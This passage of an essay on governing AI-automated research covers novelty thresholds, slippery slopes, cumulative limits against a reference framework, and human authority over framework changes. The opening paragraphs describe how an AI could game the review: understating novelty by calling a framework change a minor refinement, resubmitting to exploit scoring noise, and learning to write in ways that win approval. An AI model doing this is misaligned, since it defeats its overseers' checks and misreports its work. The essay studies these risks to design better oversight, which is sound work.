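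An AI could also manipulate the score. Describing a framework change as a minor refinement might take two points off its apparent novelty. Dangerous work at 8 would then look like work at 6, and a threshold of 5 would allow 159 pieces in a thousand instead of one or two. An AI could also exploit random scoring errors if it may resubmit the same project and get a fresh score each time. With a threshold of 6, ten attempts raise its chance of approval from 2.3 per cent to about 21 per cent. Even without intending to manipulate the score, an AI may learn to write in whatever way lowers it if training rewards it for getting proposals approved.

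Errors may also be correlated. If two reviewers each miss 2.3 per cent of the dangerous work and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same dangerous piece only about once in two thousand times. But if they share a blind spot, the second may catch nothing the first missed. Similarly, suppose all of the thousand attempts use a new kind of idea whose novelty the scoring method underrates by three points. They will score 5 on average, and a threshold of 5 will allow about half of them. Testing the method on older ideas would not have revealed the problem. A single AI that reuses the same idea in every project is more likely to produce correlated errors than a thousand unrelated scientists.

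### Thresholds that AI companies use

AI companies already set thresholds on scales without natural breaks, and the automation of AI research is a close parallel to novelty. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, uses "automation" for any use of AI that speeds up the research and engineering that improve AI, from help with a few lines of code to running the whole process. The workshop's participants disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off. New data might not settle the matter, since each side could fit the same results into its own account of how research works.

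Anthropic has set a threshold on this scale, which it described in February 2026 in terms of AI doubling the rate of progress. A doubling is easy to state, but there is no direct way to measure the rate of progress in AI. Readers said the wording was unclear, and in April Anthropic published a clearer definition, which it said did not significantly change the substance.

Measuring the automation is harder than defining it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking several indicators together, such as how researchers spend their time, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how many faults people later find in its work. The paper argues that no single indicator is reliable but each can make up for weaknesses in the others. This works only if the indicators have different weaknesses. Staff surveys about productivity and about automation, for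 instance, might both be inaccurate because people misjudge how much AI helps them.

It is hard to show that a model is safely below a threshold when the measurement is poor. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research in any field. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the argument with access to some unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. Part of the evidence was a survey about the model's use, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. The criticism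 doesn't show that the risk was high, but it does mean that the measurement had a large error of unknown size.

Automation could also cause harm below the threshold. Toner and colleagues describe two dangers, that people will understand and control less of the research, and that they will have less time to respond to new capabilities. Both grow with the degree of automation, so either could cause harm before progress doubles. Chan and colleagues suggest looking at the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it by giving them better tools and more complete records. A threshold on the gap would track the harm more closely than one on the speed of research, although the gap may be even harder to measure.

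OpenAI dealt with uncertainty differently in 2026, when it treated a model as having reached a capability level if it could not rule that out. Suppose the laboratory in the novelty example rules out a level of 8 only when work at 8 would score that low no more than once in a thousand times. It then has to block everything that scores above about 4.9, which is almost the same as using a threshold of 5.

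The two policies give different results when measurement gets worse. If the standard deviation of the error doubles to 2, a fixed threshold of 5 allows 67 dangerous pieces in a thousand instead of one or two. The "cannot rule out" policy lowers its threshold to about 1.8 and still allows only one, but it stops 86 per cent of the harmless work. The developer therefore loses useful research when measurement is poor and has a reason to improve it, whereas under a fixed threshold the burden falls on whoever suffers the harm.

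But the threshold can't distinguish between models if nobody can ever rule out the danger, because every model then counts as over it. Toner and colleagues think it may be difficult to rule out an extreme acceleration of AI research in advance. A designer who wants to use this policy for novelty has to say beforehand what evidence would be enough to rule out a framework change.

### When the rule itself slides

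A designer who fully answers the line claim can set a sharp threshold, but other people may still move it later. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. The two decisions need not lie on a continuum, and there may be a good distinction between them. The risk depends on whether the people who decide later will draw the line in the same place.

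Volokh, a legal scholar, was writing about legislatures and courts, but several of the mechanisms he describes could easily operate in a laboratory. For example, people have limited time and save it for large decisions, so a series of small changes may meet less resistance than one large change. Suppose a laboratory raises its threshold from 5 to 6 in five steps of 0.2. The number of dangerous pieces it allows per thousand rises from 1.4 to 2.6, 4.7, 8.2, 13.9 and finally 22.8, which is a 17-fold increase even though no single step doubles the number.

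Courts do something similar when they apply a vague rule. Volokh suggests that most observers will accept any decision within a zone that looks reasonable. A later judge is less likely to examine earlier decisions sceptically if they lie close together than if one stands out. Judges are also used to presenting each decision as fully in line with precedent, so they may persuade themselves that the rule was always this broad. A review board that compares each proposal only with the last one it approved is likely to drift in the same way. Comparing every proposal with a fixed set of examples chosen at the start would be safer.

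A decision can also change who has influence. Volokh imagines that half of voters own guns. Owners oppose a ban on handguns by 80 to 20, and non-owners support it by 75 to 25, so the ban loses by 52.5 to 47.5. A law then makes guns harder to buy, and over the years the share of owners falls to 40 per cent. The ban now wins by 53 to 47, although neither group has changed its mind. Similarly, if a laboratory lets one department's AI make modest reframings, the number of researchers whose projects depend on them could grow each year. Those researchers would have good reason to support the next extension.

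Other mechanisms depend on how much money or work a policy takes. Registering guns tells the government where they are, which would make it cheaper to confiscate them later. Similarly, once a laboratory has built the software that lets an AI work with revised concepts, allowing more revision takes little extra work. An intermediate rule may also collapse because it is too hard to run. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, a later version of this part of the article on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh recalls that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so difficult to administer. A review band is also an intermediate rule, and if it wears out its reviewers, the laboratory may start approving or refusing everything in the band.

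The objector tends to overlook that refusing everything would be a slide towards strictness. Volokh notes that when people evade a rule, others often extend it to close the loophole. A laboratory that caught its AI disguising a framework change might ban a wider class of reframings, and after a few such bans the AI could be unable to solve puzzles.

Volokh thinks only some slopes are slippery. He lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. He also warns that fear of a slope can keep people from agreeing on a good policy. A firm outer limit can help, because people accept small changes more readily when they trust that the large one is ruled out. By this reasoning, a laboratory with a dependable ban on framework change could safely be less strict about small reframings.

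The reasons a board gives also matter. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, written partly in response to Volokh, treats slippery slopes in law and policy as working through the arguments given for each decision, because these decisions usually require justification. If a board approves a proposal because it is only slightly more novel than the last one, the same reason will apply to every later proposal that is slightly more novel than the one before. The board could instead approve a proposal because accepted tests can settle the result and no safety rule uses the concepts it changes, a reason that won't apply to some later proposals.

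### Holding a line against one's own later judgement

A slide is hardest to stop when each decision changes what the people making the next one will accept. Suppose a board is comfortable with any threshold up to half a point above the one it is used to. It starts at 5 and would refuse 6, but it accepts 5.5. After a year of working with 5.5, that threshold feels normal, and the board is now willing to accept 6. After six such decisions the threshold is 8, and the board was comfortable with every increase.

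The original board could refuse to move, but this would give up a change it considers harmless. It could instead choose a stopping point in advance and make it hard to pass. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who have to coordinate without talking tend to settle on an option that stands out, such as a round number or an established custom. A stopping point that stands out is easier to defend, because everyone can see when somebody has crossed it and no nearby point stands out as much. The board might set the limit at exactly 6 and give an outside body a veto over anything higher. Later members would then have to choose between keeping 6 and having no agreed limit, which is a more serious choice than one between 6 and 6.5.

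A conspicuous threshold may still be the wrong one. The board chose 6 when it knew less about the score and the AI than it will later, and good evidence might come to favour 4 or 7. It can prepare for this by writing down beforehand what sort of evidence would justify a change, and that inconvenience would not.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows how hard it is for a company to bind itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptably low. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those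 protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise in its original form. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. A news summary, *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, reports that the new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also reports that the company admitted its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected.

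Anthropic made this change in one large, announced step rather than a series of small ones. But the change does illustrate two weaknesses of a stipulated threshold. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, a promise to stop there is hard to keep and hard to enforce. And a company that is cautious when its competitors are not puts itself at a disadvantage, so it has a standing reason to reconsider, whatever it believed when it made the promise.

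The later revisions have not restored the old arrangement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps the main sections of version 3.0, including the industry recommendations and the appendix on competitors. If the numbering is complete, it is the ninth version in less than three years. Some of those revisions were minor clarifications, and a company that is learning how to measure risk ought to revise its rules. But Anthropic is rewriting the policy that restrains it. GovAI notes that such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A law may not have the same thresholds or better ones, but a company cannot amend it alone.

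## Limit the total change as well as each step

A threshold on single steps, however well chosen, doesn't limit the total change. An AI could stay below the threshold at every step and still end up with a framework that nobody would have approved as a single change.

### Why "the same framework" doesn't carry over

Suppose two frameworks count as the same if they are no more than 1 apart on some scale of difference. An AI moves 0.6 from framework A to framework B, then another 0.6 in the same direction to framework C. A and B count as the same, and so do B and C. But A and C are 1.2 apart, so they count as different.

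A relation is transitive if it always carries over in a chain like this. "Exactly as tall as" is transitive: if Ann is exactly as tall as Bob and Bob is exactly as tall as Carl, then Ann is exactly as tall as Carl. "About as tall as" is not transitive, and neither is "in the same framework as" when it means "close enough". A rule on single steps compares each framework only with the one before it, so it can't limit the distance between the first and the last. Reducing the permitted step to 0.1 only means that the AI gets from A to C in twelve moves instead of two.

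How far an AI actually gets depends on direction. Twenty reframings of size 0.5 come to 10 if they all point the same way. If their directions are independent, the typical total is much smaller:

0.5 × √20 ≈ 2.2

Independent steps are at right angles on average, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance after twenty steps is about 20 × 0.25 = 5, which makes the distance about 2.2.

Even a slight tendency for steps to go in the same direction matters a lot once there are many of them. Suppose each step moves 0.1 on average in one shared direction and is otherwise random. Twenty steps then typically cover about 3.0, compared with 2.2 without the shared tendency, and a thousand steps cover about 101, compared with 16. The gap widens because the shared part grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part grows only with its square root. The accumulation claim therefore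 depends on whether anything pushes reframings in a common direction, even weakly.

### What could make small steps line up

A persistent anomaly might keep successive reframings moving in the same direction. If one reframing fails to remove the anomaly, researchers still have the same reason to try again, and they tend to keep reframings that reduce it. But researchers who share a problem may still go in different directions, as the phlogiston chemists did, because they can tell from an anomaly that something in the framework is wrong, but not which part to change.

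A shared measure of success can also align steps. In the forum discussion *What do paradigm shifts look like?*, a contributor who claims only an amateur's knowledge of economic history compares steam engines with medicine. Engineers spent about a century making Thomas Newcomen's engine less wasteful and more powerful. Sadi Carnot then worked out his ideal heat engine from the engines they had built, and his work helped to found thermodynamics. Early improvements in medicine, such as the cowpox vaccine and several ways of preventing scurvy, did not add up in this way, and germ theory relied much more on the study of microbes than on them. One difference may be that engineers could compare all engines by how much work they did per ton of coal, whereas a cure for scurvy and a vaccine had no common measure.

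This is worrying for AI, because developers usually train and select AI systems by a score. Selection can align steps even if the proposals are random. Suppose a framework has 100 independent elements, and a laboratory tries 1,000 random changes of size 0.5 and keeps the one that most improves the score. That change typically moves the framework about 0.16 in the direction that raises the score. After twenty rounds, the framework has moved about 3.2 in that direction alone, without anyone planning it.

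### From Planck's radiation law to quantum mechanics

Quantum theory is a useful test because it began with Max Planck, a conservative physicist, working on a technical puzzle and ended in one of the largest framework changes in science. A closed cavity at a steady temperature fills with radiation, and Gustav Kirchhoff had shown in 1859 that the amount at each frequency doesn't depend on the material of the walls. Physicists wanted a formula for that amount. Planck also hoped to use the problem to prove that the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never decreases, whereas Ludwig Boltzmann thought a decrease was only very improbable.

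Galison tells the story in *Kuhn and the Quantum Controversy*. By 1899 Planck had derived a formula that seemed to fit the measurements, but more accurate ones soon ruled it out. In October 1900 he found a better formula, and to derive it he turned to Boltzmann's statistical methods, which he had long avoided. He pictured the walls as a collection of resonators, or tiny electrical oscillators, and counted the ways of sharing *P* equal portions of energy among *N* of them:

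W = (N + P − 1)! / ((N − 1)! P!)

The exclamation mark means that a whole number is multiplied by every smaller whole number down to 1. With two resonators and three portions, *W* is 4, because the first resonator can have none, one, two or three portions. In Boltzmann's theory of gases, the final result did not depend on the size of the portions, but Planck had to give each portion the fixed size *h*ν, where ν is the resonator's frequency and *h* is a new constant.

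If the portions shrink to nothing, a resonator's average energy at temperature *T* is *kT* at every frequency, where *k* is another constant. With Planck's portions it is:

hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Planck's value is about 95 per cent of the older one when *h*ν is a tenth of *kT*, but less than 0.05 per cent of it when *h*ν is ten times *kT*. A reviewer who tested only low frequencies would have mistaken Planck's change for a slight correction.

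Historians still disagree about how large a step Planck took. Klein's *Max Planck and Beginnings of the Quantum Theory* (1961) dates the first appearance of energy quanta to Planck's lecture of 14 December 1900. Klein thinks Planck had restricted each resonator to whole multiples of *h*ν. Kuhn argued in *Black-Body Theory and the Quantum Discontinuity, 1894-1912* (1978) that Planck still thought a resonator could have any energy and used portions of size *h*ν only for counting. In Kuhn's view, the revolution began in 1906, when Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest showed that Planck's law required a break with the older physics.

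The essay collection *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000) provides evidence on this dispute. Olivier Darrigol points to a sentence in Planck's lecture that is almost never quoted. If dividing the total energy by the size of a portion did not give a whole number, Planck was content to use a nearby one. This would be odd if he believed that resonators could hold only whole portions. Darrigol concludes that Kuhn was right about Planck's intentions, but finds a serious flaw in Kuhn's argument. If Planck had followed Boltzmann's method as faithfully as Kuhn thought, he would have got the older value, *kT*, and the wrong radiation law.

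Galison doubts that Planck was doing either "classical" or "quantum" physics in 1900, because Planck was worried about entropy and had not thought through whether energy is continuous. Potters, in *Opening up HPS-debates*, argues that Kuhn's own position was closer to this view than his critics assumed. If historians with decades of hindsight can't agree on whether Planck had left the old framework, a reviewer in 1900 could hardly have refused him permission for leaving it. Galison also notes that Kuhn described Copernicus similarly, as a specialist whose revolutionary idea was a by-product of solving a technical problem.

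The later steps each kept a good deal of the older physics:

| Year | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Planck counts energy in portions of size *h*ν | James Clerk Maxwell's theory of radiation |
| 1905 | Einstein treats high-frequency light as separate quanta | The wave theory for ordinary optics |
| 1907 | Einstein applies quanta to the heat in solids | Atoms that vibrate about fixed positions |
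| 1913 | Niels Bohr allows electrons only certain orbits | Newton's mechanics within each orbit |
| 1925–26 | Werner Heisenberg, Erwin Schrödinger and others replace definite orbits with quantum mechanics | Planck's law and the constant *h* |

Not all of these steps were small. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein called his 1905 paper "very revolutionary" in a letter to a friend. A strict limit on single steps might have stopped that paper, though probably not Planck's.

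Planck's law seems to have aligned the steps after 1905. Experiments supported it so well that physicists couldn't abandon it, and it conflicted with one part of the older physics after another. Einstein imagined a box containing gas, resonators and radiation at the same temperature. The theory of gases gave the resonators a different average energy from the one Planck's law required. In 1907 he treated the atoms of a solid as resonators, which brought the conflict into the theory of heat. Planck tried to confine the quantum to his resonators, but according to Büttner and colleagues, every limit he set proved too restrictive.

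This differs somewhat from the persistent anomaly of Kuhn's theory, because no crisis came first. Büttner and colleagues find little sign of a crisis between 1900 and 1906. Physicists did not widely accept that they had to revise their foundations until around the international Solvay conference of 1911. The crisis came after the change because the contradictions appeared only once people had connected Planck's law with the rest of physics. Einstein's letters of 1901 already contained several of his later ideas about quanta, but he was ready to drop them because he had not yet found that they conflicted with anything important. An overseer who waits for signs of crisis may therefore act too late.

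Some of the steps also went sideways or back. In 1908 Planck suggested that resonators absorb energy only above a threshold but emit it continuously. By 1911 he had reversed this, suggesting that they absorb energy continuously and emit it in quanta. In November 1910 Einstein had great hopes of solving the radiation problem without light quanta. Klein and Kuhn disagree about where Planck started, so Klein regards Planck's later theories as a retreat from the quantum, while Kuhn regards them as an advance towards it. Measuring the direction of a step therefore requires a clear record of the starting point.

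### Replacing a framework one part at a time

In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher Larry Laudan explained how a field can replace its whole framework although there is no moment at which everything changes. He distinguished a field's theories (T), its methods for testing them (M) and its aims (A). Kuhn often wrote as if all three change together. Laudan thought that scientists usually replace one at a time and use the others to justify the replacement:

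(T1, M1, A1) → (T2, M1, A1) → (T2, M2, A1) → (T2, M2, A2)

Any two neighbours share two parts, but the first and last share none. Someone who compares only the first and last will think that the field changed in a single step.

In Laudan's main example, many eighteenth-century natural philosophers thought they should accept only theories drawn directly from observation. But some of the most successful theories of the time were about invisible fluids and particles and could not meet this standard. Defenders of these theories began to argue that scientists may test a hypothesis by its consequences. Later, people came to accept that science could aim at knowledge of things nobody can observe.

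Planck fits this pattern fairly well. In 1900 he adopted Boltzmann's method of counting but still aimed to show that the entropy law has no exceptions. According to Darrigol, he accepted the statistical view of entropy only around 1914. Theories of light and atoms changed in the meantime. Serious dispute over whether physics should aim to describe what an atom does between measurements began only after 1926, between Bohr and Einstein. *Laudan's Model of Axiological Change and the Bohr-Einstein Debate* applies Laudan's model to that dispute ("axiological" here means "about aims").

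Laudan wanted to show that deep changes in science can be rational, since scientists always have something fixed to judge by. But if reviewers ask only whether current standards support each change, they may be right to approve every one and still end up with the whole original framework replaced. It would help to keep separate, dated records of an AI's theories, methods and aims, and to compare each with its original version. Changes of method deserve attention even if the AI's conclusions stay the same, because the AI will use the new method to judge its next idea.

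### Why the stopping point has to come first

The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) imagines a man who has good reason to take every step but ends up worse off than when he started. He wears a device that can cause pain, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so turning it up for another $10,000 always seems worthwhile. At the top he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

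The man prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. He fails because he only ever compares the next setting with the present one. He doesn't lack willpower, since he could stop at any time, and his preferences never change, unlike those of the review board, which grew used to each higher threshold.

Quinn advises the man to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though he will still prefer the next setting when he reaches it. This conflicts with a common view of rational choice, that nobody should pass up an available option they prefer. Some philosophers reply that a person whose preferences run in a circle should reconsider them first. But there is broad agreement about what the man should do. White (2017) thinks he should advance at least a few times and stop before the pain gets too bad, and defends this by reasoning from a hypothetical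 plan. A laboratory that forgot to set a limit could reason similarly, by asking which limit it would have chosen at the start.

The chosen point may be arbitrary, since setting 15 may be no better than 16, but the man has to choose while he is still thinking about the whole dial. He would also do better if he could feel setting 0 again each week. Suppose the smallest difference he can feel is 20 settings. He will never notice a change if he only compares each week with the last, but he will notice one at setting 20 if he compares it with 0.

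### Measuring from a reference framework

A laboratory can make this kind of comparison by recording its framework on a fixed date and measuring every later version against that reference. It could then require each proposed reframing to be a step of no more than, say, 0.5 and to leave the framework no more than 3 from the reference. An AI that takes steps of 0.5 in the same direction reaches the second limit after six steps. If the steps are independent, it typically takes about 36, and with a shared tendency of 0.1 per step, it takes about 20. The limit therefore stops steady movement in one direction soonest, which is the kind of change the objector fears.

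Measuring the distance from the reference directly is better than adding up the steps. If an AI tries an idea and then drops it, the sum counts both changes, even though the framework is back where it started. Errors also accumulate in the sum. If each measurement has an independent error of 0.3, the sum of 36 measurements has a typical error of 1.8, while a single comparison with the reference has an error of 0.3.

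A direct comparison with the reference can also catch changes made in small steps. A reviewer who ignores movements below 0.2 would miss three successive shifts of 0.1 in the same direction, but would notice that each element was now 0.3 from the reference.

Two AIs can both stay within this limit and still be far apart. For example, if each is 3 from the reference in opposite directions, they are 6 from each other. If people or other AIs have to combine the two AIs' work, the laboratory needs a separate limit on the distance between them.

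A written reference is likely to omit assumptions that nobody thinks to state. A physicist listing the principles of physics in early 1900 might not have mentioned that energy is continuous. Darrigol credits the historian Allan Needell with pointing out that "classical physics" is a later idealisation, and that physicists around 1900 had several open and changing theories. A laboratory has an advantage over historians of physics, because it can keep a copy of the AI and its notes from the reference date. If somebody thinks of an important question six years later, they can ask both the old copy and the current AI.

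### How a total limit can fail

Somebody has to decide when to update the reference. An AI held close to the physics of early 1900 would have been nearly useless to physicists by 1930. But each time the laboratory moves the reference to the AI's current position, the AI can move the full distance again, so frequent updates turn the total limit back into a limit on single steps. With a limit of 3, ten updates allow the AI to move up to 33 from its starting point.

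The laboratory could keep the old references and require the AI to stay within 3 of the latest and within 6 of the first. It could also base each update on what the field has accepted, regardless of what the AI now uses. This safeguard is weaker if the field accepted a change because of the AI's results. Whoever approves an update should at least know how far the new reference is from every earlier one.

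Accepted changes also alter the people who measure the total change. Darrigol argues that physicists who later read Planck's 1900 paper often reinterpreted it for their own purposes, and that Klein relied partly on their readings. A reviewer in 1913 who already thought in quanta might have found them in the 1900 paper too, and concluded that physics had hardly changed. People who have used an AI's new concepts for a year could misread their own reference framework in the same way.

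Regrading old examples would help reveal this. A laboratory could also bring in reviewers who have never used the new concepts. These reviewers would probably read the reference more accurately but understand the AI's current framework less well, so it makes sense to use both kinds of reviewer and look closely at their disagreements.

Speed is harder to deal with. A field that makes one reframing of 0.5 a year, always in the same direction, uses up an allowance of 3 in six years. An AI that makes one such reframing an hour uses it up in six hours, or in about a day and a half if the directions are independent. It then has to stop reframing until people have reviewed the changes, and each day of waiting gives them a reason to raise the limit or update the reference.

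People need time to understand what has changed, and a larger allowance would not give them more of it. Physicists had eleven years between Planck's law and the Solvay conference to find out what the law conflicted with. An AI might take several comparable steps before anyone had connected the first with the rest of the field. The laboratory could therefore limit how far the framework moves each month, for example to 0.5, and leave the AI free to solve puzzles that need no further reframing. Copies of the AI that use one another's results should share one allowance. Otherwise a thousand copies could each use up a separate allowance, and the laboratory could adopt the most useful change from each.

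## Reserve the power to revise the framework for people

Every limit discussed so far requires someone to measure how novel an AI's work is. The second reply to the argument from small steps avoids much of this difficulty. It lets the AI produce ideas and results, however novel, but people keep the authority to change the framework it works from.

It helps to separate the powers to propose, adopt and act on a reframing. Proposing a reframing means putting it forward and arguing for it. Adopting it means making it the basis of further work. Acting on it means, for example, running an experiment, ordering a chemical or editing a program.

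People can have one of these powers without the others. In 1551 the astronomer Erasmus Reinhold published tables of planetary positions calculated with Copernicus's methods. Astronomers across Europe used the tables, though most still believed that the earth stood still. They acted on Copernicus's work without adopting his framework. A toxicology department might instead adopt a new theory of how a poison works but forbid its staff to make the poison.

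### One laboratory's rules

Suppose a laboratory uses an AI to look for alloys that resist corrosion in seawater. The AI might suggest changes to the questions it investigates, the concepts it sorts results by, its methods, its standards of evidence, its goals or its own design, which includes its code, training and instructions. The laboratory could divide the three powers like this:

| What might change | Who may propose | Who may adopt | What the AI may do before people adopt it |
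|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | AI or people | The AI within the approved project, people outside it | Make a short preliminary study |
| Concepts | AI or people | People | Use them in labelled simulations |
| Methods | AI or people | The AI if the method reproduces 50 known results, otherwise people | Try them on spare samples |
| Standards of evidence | AI or people | People, including one from outside the project | Recalculate past results to show the effect |
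| Goals | People, though the AI may report conflicts | People | Nothing |
| The AI's own design | People, though the AI may report faults | People from outside the project | Nothing |

The AI has the most freedom with questions, because a bad question mainly wastes time and money. Standards of evidence need more protection because people rely on them when they judge everything else. Suppose the AI tests 200 coatings that do nothing. If the laboratory accepts results that chance would produce at most one time in 20, about 10 of the coatings will seem to work. If it relaxes the standard to one time in five, about 40 will, and people choosing a coating will see that they all meet the relaxed standard.

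The last column matters if puzzle-solving often requires some reframing. The AI can doubt an assumption, work out what would follow if it were false, and show people the results without anyone's permission. It needs permission only before it builds other work on the change.

A change in one row can also affect another. An alloy that loses almost no metal but cracks under load will look excellent if the laboratory measures corrosion by metal lost, but useless if it measures corrosion by strength lost. Redefining corrosion would therefore change which alloys meet the laboratory's goal, without anyone proposing a new goal. Whoever adopts a concept should check what else in the table depends on it.

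### Why approval can be yes or no

Approval of a reframing can depend on whether people have performed a formal act, even though novelty comes in degrees. Marriage works the same way. Affection also comes in degrees, but in law two people are either married or not, so the registrar doesn't have to decide how much affection is enough.

The laboratory could keep its framework in a numbered document. The AI would start each task from the current version, say version 12, and propose any reframing as an edit to the text. Version 13 would take effect only when an authorised person signed it. Anyone could then check which version is in force, even if historians would disagree about whether version 13 was a framework change.

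This deals with much of the line claim. If an authorised person signs only one of two almost equally novel reframings, the AI is allowed to build on that one and not the other. Premise 3, that there is no good ground for treating reframings so close in novelty differently, is then false of the AI's permissions. The objector can still ask whether the person had a good reason to sign one and refuse the other, since a yes-or-no decision can be arbitrary or mistaken.

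The accumulation claim still holds, since people could sign a thousand small changes that together replace the whole document. But every change would have a date and a name, so a reviewer could compare the current version with the reference framework. The laboratory could also return to version 12 if version 20 turned out badly, and repeat whatever work relied on the versions in between.

The laboratory still has to decide what needs a signature. If only large reframings need one, it has to measure novelty again. If every new belief needs one, the AI can't report a melting point without permission. A better rule is to require a signature for any change to the document's text, however small. This rule draws a clear line, but it protects only the parts of the framework that somebody thought to write down.

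### What people still decide at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies already divide research between people and AI, though not in order to confine AI to normal science. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that does clearly specified research under a person's direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still choose what to investigate and which findings deserve more work, and they have the final say on scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. So people keep the power to adopt new questions and goals, while the agents work within the tasks they are given.

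By mid-August the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the people's. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An hour of an agent's running time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's work.

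Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention might range from correcting a file name to abandoning the whole approach, so the figure doesn't show who chose the concepts and methods. In the other successful tasks nobody intervened, so accepting or rejecting the finished result was the only way people could exercise the power to adopt.

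OpenAI also sorted the agents' output tokens by type of work and found that very few were for high-level planning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* concludes that such planning remained rare, but a decision to drop a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. Planning would therefore be a small share of the tokens even if the agents did most of the planning.

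Anthropic measures the division by how far people are involved in each task. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5. The top three levels are:

- Level 3, "collaborates": the AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and puts the parts together.
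- Level 4, "leads": the AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- Level 5, "autonomous": the AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

Anthropic calls these automation levels AL3, AL4 and AL5, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of them. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. At AL5, an AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

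From AL3 to AL4, the AI takes over many of the decisions within a task, including those about method. People still decide whether to adopt the final output at AL4, and lose that power only at AL5. But the levels don't measure how important the output is. An AI that cleans up a dataset at AL5 may have no effect on the framework, while one that designs a new test of model quality at AL4 may change the standard of evidence for all later work. A laboratory would need to combine the levels with a table like the one above and permit AL5 only in some rows.

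The ratings are also uncertain. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Toner and colleagues note that evidence about such automation comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

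METR has since investigated with access to internal data. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by helping researchers, and can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. This is consistent with the absence of any work at AL5. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. So outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

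Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that shows how productive an AI can be when people keep only some of the powers. A group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, which cost about $18,000.

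People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. In the table's terms, people kept control of the question and the standard of evidence but left the methods to the agents. The agents still did very well, so reserving those two powers seems to have hindered them little in this case. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a laboratory should check more than the score before it adopts a method.

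### Designs that leave a power out

Instead of relying on rules about what an AI may do, some researchers would build an AI that lacks one of the powers. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. It has two parts. One, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions by combining the theories' predictions:

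P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

Here P stands for probability, the vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding the results for all the theories. Suppose an established theory of corrosion has a probability of 0.9 and gives an alloy an 80 per cent chance of surviving ten years in seawater. A rival theory has a probability of 0.1 and gives the alloy a 20 per cent chance. The alloy's overall chance of surviving is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent.

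Now suppose an experiment produces a result that was nine times as likely under the rival theory. By Bayes's theorem, the two theories become equally probable, and the answer falls to 50 per cent. With more evidence of the same kind, the AI would rely almost entirely on the rival. Its working framework would have changed because the rival's probability rose, without the AI or anyone else deciding to adopt the new theory.

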